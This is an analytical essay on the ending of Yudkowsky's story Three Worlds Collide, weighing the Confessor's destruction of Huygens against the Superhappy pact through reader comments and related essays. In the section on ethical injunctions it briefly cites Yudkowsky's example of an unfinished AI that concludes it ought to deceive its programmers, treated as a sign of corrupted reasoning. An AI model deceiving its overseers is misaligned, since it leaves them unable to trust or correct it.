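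The claim that nobody else would have acted in time has better support. The Pilot had lost control of himself and had no plan that would save the Babyeater children. In the Normal Ending, the Superhappy ship that follows the *Impossible* home sends out smaller ships to watch the rest of the human network, and after that it is too late to cut the Superhappies off at Huygens. In the True Ending, the crew gain time by arranging for the Superhappies to hear "a plausible lie", which the story doesn't reveal. The President already knows that a single ship can destroy a star, although she doesn't know how. Her government could have considered the question if the crew had asked, but the crew would have been asking it to approve the death of its own people.

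### "Stepping in front of a bullet"

The Confessor also tells the Master that he isn't really steering humanity's future, just "stepping in front of a bullet". This defense has some merit. The ancients stay out of power so that the young can decide what humanity becomes, and the Superhappies were about to take most of that decision away. By stopping them, he leaves that decision to the humans beyond Huygens. He will also be dead within hours, so he can't keep the power he has taken or use it for anything else.

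But someone who steps in front of a bullet takes it himself, and most of the people who die at Huygens never agreed to die. The Confessor also contradicts himself. He says that what he is doing isn't even advice, let alone an order, and in the next sentence he says it is appropriate that he should be the one who "orders this thing done". Sacrificing a whole world to keep humanity unaltered is a choice about humanity's future, even if it leaves many later choices open.

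The Confessor says that he has betrayed his calling three times over, but he doesn't list the betrayals. Plausibly, they are stunning a sane man, taking command and interfering in politics. Showing his face might also count, since he pulls back his hood as he says this. Or he may only mean that he has betrayed his calling completely. On any reading, he accepts that he has broken his oath and doesn't try to excuse himself by declaring Akon mad.

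### Rules against trusting yourself

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), published a few months before the story, Yudkowsky wrote about people who break rules for the greater good. He suggested that humans run on "corrupted hardware". Some of our ancestors may have sincerely meant well when they overthrew bad leaders, then used their new power to benefit themselves and so left more descendants. If so, people have evolved to feel righteous about seizing power, and that feeling is poor evidence that they should.

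Suppose taking over is best in one crisis out of a thousand, and people always recognise that crisis. If they also wrongly believe the same of a tenth of the other 999, there will be about a hundred false alarms for every real case. Someone who feels sure he ought to take over would then be right about 1% of the time. Yudkowsky's solution was the rule "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe."

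Yudkowsky called rules of this kind ethical injunctions. In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), he argued that a clever person can't rely on allowing for his own bias and calculating again, because the second calculation might be corrupt too. He gave the example of an unfinished AI that concludes it ought to deceive its programmers. That conclusion probably means something has gone wrong, so the AI should shut down without first working out whether shutting down is best. A Confessor's oath can work in the same way. A Confessor who concludes that he must take command should suspect his own reasoning.

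The Confessor has one good answer to this, that he gains no lasting power, but he does gain some hope of redemption. In *Atonement*, the last part of the story, he tells the crew that he raped and murdered a girl when he was seventeen, and that perhaps what he is doing now finally makes up for it. It has also bothered him for centuries that he hid while other people saved the world. Then he says that he feels better. A man who has wanted to redeem himself for so long should be especially suspicious when he concludes that the world needs him to do something terrible. He tells the crew himself that people who believe they are right can kill billions by pressing a button, whether or not they are right.

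He also acts fast. Yudkowsky complained in the same essay that people abandon their ethics without looking "twice and then a third time" for alternatives. The Confessor had made the crew discuss the Babyeaters before proposing solutions, but he stuns Akon and orders the ship to Huygens without first letting them discuss it.

Yet Yudkowsky doubted that such rules could be absolute, because he didn't think the universe was kind enough for that. His example was the sinking of the *Hydro*, a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for the German nuclear programme during the Second World War. Knut Haukelid and three others slipped aboard to sabotage it. The watchman found them, believed their story that they were escaping the Gestapo, and let them stay. Haukelid considered warning him, decided this might endanger the mission, and shook his hand instead. The sinking killed eighteen people. Yudkowsky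 thought Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he wrote that he couldn't say a word against what Haukelid did.

The Confessor kills nearly a billion times as many people as Haukelid did, to prevent something that most of them might have survived. He is also trying to protect every human who will ever live, and unlike Haukelid he gives a warning, even though the Superhappies might arrive during the delay.

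## The view that the Confessor was wrong

The Confessor stuns Akon shortly after Akon weighs the pact and decides to accept it, and never tells him why he should refuse. Several readers of the True Ending thought Akon had decided correctly. In his introduction to *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky says the story proved "widely popular and widely criticized". The comments show that readers disagreed about the ending, but not what proportion took each side.

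### Akon's reasons

Akon compares the pact with what humans were about to do to the Babyeaters. The crew's best plan was to ask the Superhappies to alter the Babyeater children's minds, so that they wouldn't grow up wanting to eat their young, and to sterilise the adults. Adults who couldn't be sterilised and wouldn't surrender would go to prison. If that cost too much, humans would kill most of them and keep enough alive to preserve the culture for the children. Akon called this "not too bad". The plan offered the Babyeaters nothing in return, whereas the Superhappies proposed to change themselves as well as everyone else.

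He also has the impression that the Superhappies would have proposed the same terms if they had been the weaker party. He can't know this, and their readiness to force the terms on the Babyeaters counts against it. But they do keep their side of the bargain in the Normal Ending. Their ships used to have pulsating shapes that hurt human eyes, but the ships that reach Earth are shifting crystal that both humans and Babyeaters would find beautiful. The Superhappies have therefore changed their own tastes before changing any humans.

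Akon admits that the pact would make humans "something less than human", but not much less. He says they would still have art, stories and love, and that he has gone whole hours without pain himself and it wasn't that bad.

His last reason comes from the supernova weapon. Any species that can travel between stars can also destroy them, so he supposes that those that can't cooperate wipe themselves out before anyone meets them. The Babyeaters and the Superhappies avoided this. Humanity survived only because its physicists hid the weapon, and Akon thinks this makes humanity something of an impostor among the other two. The True Ending supports his point, since humans destroy one of their own inhabited systems within hours of learning how.

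The Confessor made part of this case himself when he told Akon in private that the Superhappies "aren't so far from us" and that their civilisation isn't hateful to humans, however the Superhappies regard humans.

### The Normal Ending

"Last Tears" is set a few weeks after Akon's return. He stands on the balcony of a guarded hotel on Earth, above streets full of people waiting for the Superhappy ships. Many of them would like to attack him.

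A quarter of the *Impossible*'s crew killed themselves when they learned the terms of the pact, and Akon thinks others waited only to be with their families first. He expects the proportion on Earth to be higher, but the government won't publish figures. Workers carry the bodies out in plain boxes in case the Superhappy ship overhead is watching, because the Superhappies would have tried to stop the deaths. Many parents have killed their children too. The government threatened to confiscate these parents' property, but the threat deterred few of them because they were about to die themselves.

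Akon understands their fear but not their choice. Death turns every part of a person into nothing, so he can't see how it could be a smaller change than the one they were fleeing. He also thinks the parents wronged their children, who would have been less afraid of a world without pain. Then a tendril from one of the ships opens a door in front of him, and he steps through it into a capsule. As the capsule rises toward the ship, he pinches his arm hard to feel pain one last time. The final line is "And he lived happily ever after."

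The deaths are terrible, but not all of them count against the pact. When readers returned to the chapter in 2013, one called it a novice mistake for beings devoted to happiness to impose a change with no way out, since that drives people to desperate acts. Another answered that the Superhappies had already shown they weren't perfect at predicting humans. The government made this worse by hiding the deaths from the only people who could have slowed the process down.

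### What the pact would take

Several readers couldn't see what humanity would lose. The infants that humans ate would never have been conscious, and the altered humans wouldn't feel disgust. One reader said he objected to killing people and catching their diseases, but not to cannibalism itself, and would be curious to taste meat grown from his own cells. He also pointed out that people change greatly between the ages of five and twenty-five, and that nobody calls this a catastrophe.

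But a child usually grows up among people who understand what growing up involves. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that the Superhappies don't seem to share the human attachment to one's current self or to choosing for oneself. They mostly understand other minds through sex, which they haven't had with humans, and they can't simulate a human brain from scratch, so they might remove more than they meant to. One reader said he would accept the pact provided the change didn't damage the rest of human thought and values.

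Akon had tried to defend pain to the Lady 3rd. He said that her people hurt when others hurt, so they must also believe that pain is sometimes better than pleasure. She replied that they simply feel whatever others feel, and had never thought to make an exception for pain. If they ever met a species they couldn't repair, they would stop sharing its pain and give themselves an urge to relieve it instead. Her answer is good because it separates caring about suffering from suffering oneself. It would also defeat a plan one reader proposed, in which humans would threaten to hurt themselves until the Superhappies offered a better deal.

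All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* explains why the ending failed to persuade so many readers. It takes the Lord Pilot's last message to humanity, "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!", as a rejection of wireheading, a life spent doing nothing but directly stimulating the brain's pleasure centres. Most people wouldn't want that life because they want friends, discoveries and things to make, but the Superhappies have all of these. They came to the nova out of curiosity, they were delighted to find other species, and their technology is better than anyone else's. John Stuart Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied. All The Tropes replaces the satisfied pig with "Archimedes satisfied", which makes Socrates's choice much harder to defend.

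This confirms that the Confessor's question about having sex all day was a caricature, but it doesn't show that the Superhappies have everything humans care about. They have no fiction or jokes because they don't say things they don't believe, though they promise to learn humour and make art that humans like. A human could reasonably doubt that a species without fiction would know how to preserve human storytelling.

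Human children are a harder problem for the Confessor. Julian Morrison wrote that the only losers in the True Ending were the Superhappies, who couldn't "save" the humans. Another reader replied that he had forgotten the human children, who go on suffering because adults have a philosophy that accepts it. The difference in scale still weakens the comparison, and children can't consent to having their minds altered either. But the Confessor can't easily appeal to their consent, because at least nine in ten of the children on Huygens had no place on a ship, and none of them agreed to die for the right to feel pain.

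One reader suggested that humans could have pain switched off by default and turn it on if they later decided it mattered to them. Nobody aboard proposes anything like this, although the Lady 3rd had called her terms a "starting point" for further negotiation and said her people would look kindly on other requests. The Confessor ended the talks before humans had made a counteroffer. In his defence, they had little time to make one before a Superhappy ship followed the *Impossible* home.

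### Fifteen billion deaths

Some readers thought the Confessor was wrong because of the number of deaths alone. One would have declined the pact if it had been offered as a gift, but couldn't see preferring the death of fifteen billion people to it. Whether this reader is right depends largely on how close being altered is to being killed.

Readers had argued about this under the fifth part, mostly with the Babyeaters in mind. Dmitriy Kropivnitskiy said that anyone who forced him to become a completely different person would be murdering him, even if the change did him no mental or physical harm, and that doing this to a whole species was genocide. Another reader, Chris, agreed that changing a brain until it was effectively someone else's would kill the person, but said that forcing people to behave differently would not. By Chris's test, the pact kills people only if pain, embarrassment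 and heartbreak make up most of who they are. Akon's painless hours suggest that they don't, though the treatment would also change what people want.

When someone asked how many humans lived outside Huygens, another person replied that the number probably wouldn't matter. On this view, doing something bad to two people is less than twice as bad as doing it to one, and the total may approach a ceiling as the number of victims grows. If altering everyone can never be worse than some fixed amount *L*, and fifteen billion deaths are worse than *L*, then no population is large enough to justify destroying Huygens.

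That blocks the multiplication the President's Confessor relied on. But if deaths also have a ceiling, killing fifteen billion people may be hardly worse than killing one billion. The argument only works if the ceiling for deaths is much higher than the ceiling for alterations, or if deaths have no ceiling. Either way, it assumes that being altered is far milder than being killed, which the Lord Pilot denies.

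The suicides in the Normal Ending provide a better reply. One reader noted that humanity might number fifteen trillion, in which case the pact could kill more people than the supernova did. If people died at the crew's rate of one in four, the pact would be deadlier once humanity numbered more than sixty billion. Akon's guess about Earth would lower that figure. But most of the adults who died would have chosen to, unlike the people of Huygens, and the Confessor never mentions suicide as a reason for what he does.

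### How long the escape would last

All of this assumes that destroying Huygens keeps humanity safe. Yudkowsky expected it to keep the Superhappies away, but it would not protect humanity from other aliens. One reader would have accepted the pact for that reason, since the next species might be just as advanced and much less kind, and humanity would face it without Superhappy technology. Another reader expected the Superhappies to return eventually with a larger lead. He thought humans could compete only by building a powerful artificial intelligence, which might destroy them anyway. In the story, artificial intelligence never worked, so that option may not exist.

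Michael Vassar raised the related difficulty that species expanding exponentially should keep running into each other if there were more than a few of them to begin with. Yudkowsky had thought of this and left it as the story's version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has met any aliens. He suggested that advanced civilisations might find somewhere else to go and avoid the starlines, because travelling on them lets others know that you exist.

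Humans pose a more immediate danger. One reader asked how humanity would survive the next few months now that everyone knew about the supernova weapon. Another thought it was just a bigger atomic bomb, which people could learn to live with as they had with the first. The crew keep the method secret, sending it in code to a single scientist, but the old secret was safe because nobody suspected there was anything to find. The Confessor understood this, since he had rebuked the Engineer for letting slip in front of the other officers that he had a secret at all. The crew's warning then tells a whole world when its starline will close, and every ship that escapes carries the news to Earth. Any physicist who hears it has good reason to measure the coupling constant again.

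### Whether humanity defected

Akon accepted the pact because he thought the Superhappies had cooperated and that humans should do the same. The Confessor then took advantage of Akon's good faith. Yudkowsky explained that the Superhappies let the *Impossible* go partly because they weren't sure whether destroying an apparently cooperative ship would lead Huygens to blow itself up. He also said that Akon believed what he told them, which would defeat many ways of detecting a lie. If Akon had been planning to cheat, the Superhappies might have noticed.

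Destroying Huygens looks like defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Before the True Ending appeared, a reader named Peter reasoned that if the first ending was cooperation, the second must be defection, and that the way to defect was to destroy Huygens.

A commenter replying to another reader, Psy-Kosh, denied that this was a Prisoner's Dilemma at all. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the ranking of outcomes that the game requires, with your own move written first, C for cooperating and D for defecting. Here (C, C) is the pact, and (D, D) is separation with nothing exchanged. Someone who would rather be cut off than altered swaps the middle two:

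- Prisoner's Dilemma: (D, C) > (C, C) > (D, D) > (C, D)
- The Lord Pilot, probably: (D, C) > (D, D) > (C, C) > (C, D)

The second ranking creates no dilemma, because the Pilot prefers the outcome he gets by defecting to the mutual cooperation he gives up. The commenter added that the game would fit if the Superhappies had offered to change themselves or share their technology without altering humans, which they never did.

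The reply is correct, so calling the destruction of Huygens a defection can't by itself show that the Confessor was wrong. The charge holds only for someone who already prefers the pact to isolation, as Akon does. The Superhappies would have a grievance either way. Yudkowsky wrote that, from their standpoint, the Babyeaters had defected just by refusing the compromise, and the Superhappies would presumably see a human refusal the same way.

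One reader went further and called the Confessor's plan the closest thing to true cooperation. He took "cooperate" to mean making the best decision after accounting for how your way of deciding affects the outcome, which here meant deceiving the Superhappies through Akon and then destroying Huygens. This stretches the word's meaning a long way. He also thought that more rational players would have used the threat to Huygens to negotiate terms better for both sides than the True Ending, sparing fifteen billion people.

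### "Atonement"

In the last part of the story, as the crew wait for the blast to reach them, the Lord Pilot says they have saved the human species, and that this is the sort of thing you could repeat to yourself over and over. The Confessor, whom the narrator now calls the Kiritsugu, makes it hard for them to enjoy that thought.

The Confessor asks the others whether they would like to hear something amusing, then confesses to the rape and murder he committed at seventeen. He says that he enjoyed it and that perhaps he is now making up for it. When the Ship's Engineer points out that they have just killed fifteen billion people, the Confessor replies, "Yes, that's the amusing part."

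Then he says that the Hiroshima bomb killed perhaps seventy thousand people, and that the decent officer who dropped it would have broken down long before cutting that many throats. In his view, distance makes killing easier, and so does pride in having done the right thing for your tribe. The Pilot asks whether he means that it was *not* the right thing to do. "No," he says. "I'm saying that, right or wrong, the belief is all it takes."

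He declines to call the destruction of Huygens wrong, but he undermines the crew's best evidence that it was right, which is their own certainty. They would feel just as sure if they were mistaken. The Pilot unintentionally confirms this when he says that something inside him was screaming so loudly that it overrode everything else until humanity was safe, so he wasn't weighing Huygens against the pact.

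The Engineer, who has destroyed his home planet, wishes the blast would come sooner. The Lady Sensory suggests that the Kiritsugu stun him to spare him the pain, but he refuses, because "if hurting is that much of a crime, then the Superhappies are right". His refusal is the most convincing defence of pain in the story. But he thinks he ought to feel what he has done and accepts the pain himself, so it doesn't follow that a child with a broken finger should have to hurt.

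Near the end, the Kiritsugu lists the excuses that people of this later age would make for his crime, including poverty and a mother who probably drank while pregnant. He has never quite believed them. The Master of Fandom asks whether his life is now complete, so that he can die without regrets. The Kiritsugu laughs, and the blast cuts him off as he starts to say "Don't be ridiculous." He has just said that he feels better, but he evidently doesn't think that one act has made up for his crime.

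### Whether a story can make the argument

Robin Hanson (2009), an economist who also wrote for Overcoming Bias, objected to the whole exercise in a reply to the epilogue. He said that people hold inconsistent moral beliefs and don't like to admit it, so a good writer can shift those beliefs by choosing which dilemmas readers meet and in what order. He expected that Yudkowsky had chosen the story's dilemmas to move readers toward his own views. Hanson saw no reason to think those views were better than any other storyteller's, and said he would rather read philosophers who argue openly. An anonymous reader had already reported agreeing with Yudkowsky more after reading the story, and took that as a sign of manipulation.

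Yudkowsky answered in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* (2009) that he had set out his explicit arguments before publishing the story and had tried to present the Superhappies' case as well as he could. Hanson replied that readers shouldn't lower their guard against sneaky persuasion just because the author has argued openly elsewhere.

Yudkowsky's larger defence was that fiction conveys experience, and that experience can be a valid moral argument. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* makes its readers feel what a mother feels when a slaveholder takes her child. On his account of morality, sympathy helps determine whether slavery is wrong, so a book that evokes sympathy gives people a real reason to oppose it. The book would deceive them only if enslaved people felt nothing. He also thought that abstract arguments are easier to abuse, because it is easier to claim that slavery is good for the slave than to write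 a believable story in which it is.

Yudkowsky conceded that stories handle large numbers badly. An earlier debate had asked whether it was better to torture one person or put dust specks in the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people, and Stuart Armstrong had written a short story about the torture victim. Yudkowsky said the proper reply would be an equally vast number of stories about dust specks. He tried to email the words "DUST SPECK" repeated about a thousand times, but the mailing software stopped him. The True Ending is open to the same criticism. Readers spend eight chapters with the crew of the *Impossible* but only a few minutes with the President, and the other people of Huygens are barely more than a number. The Lady Sensory also switches off the display that shows the stranded ships.

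One reader agreed that the story presented the Superhappies' argument in its best form but thought it didn't do the same for their ending. The True Ending got two parts, with market manipulation and revealing moments for the characters, while the Normal Ending got one short part about how everybody dreaded the future. Another reader, who disagreed with destroying Huygens, couldn't find an argument in the story or the essays before it that escaping the Superhappies was worth fifteen billion lives but not worth destroying Earth and scattering the colonies. He worried that people who rejected the conclusion would also reject Yudkowsky's methods of reasoning.

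Hanson suspected that the story would pull readers toward its author's beliefs, and he was only partly right. One commenter who preferred the Superhappy ending said the story had nudged him further in that direction. He wrote that he didn't see what was so important about pain, since the internet has none and seems to work just fine.
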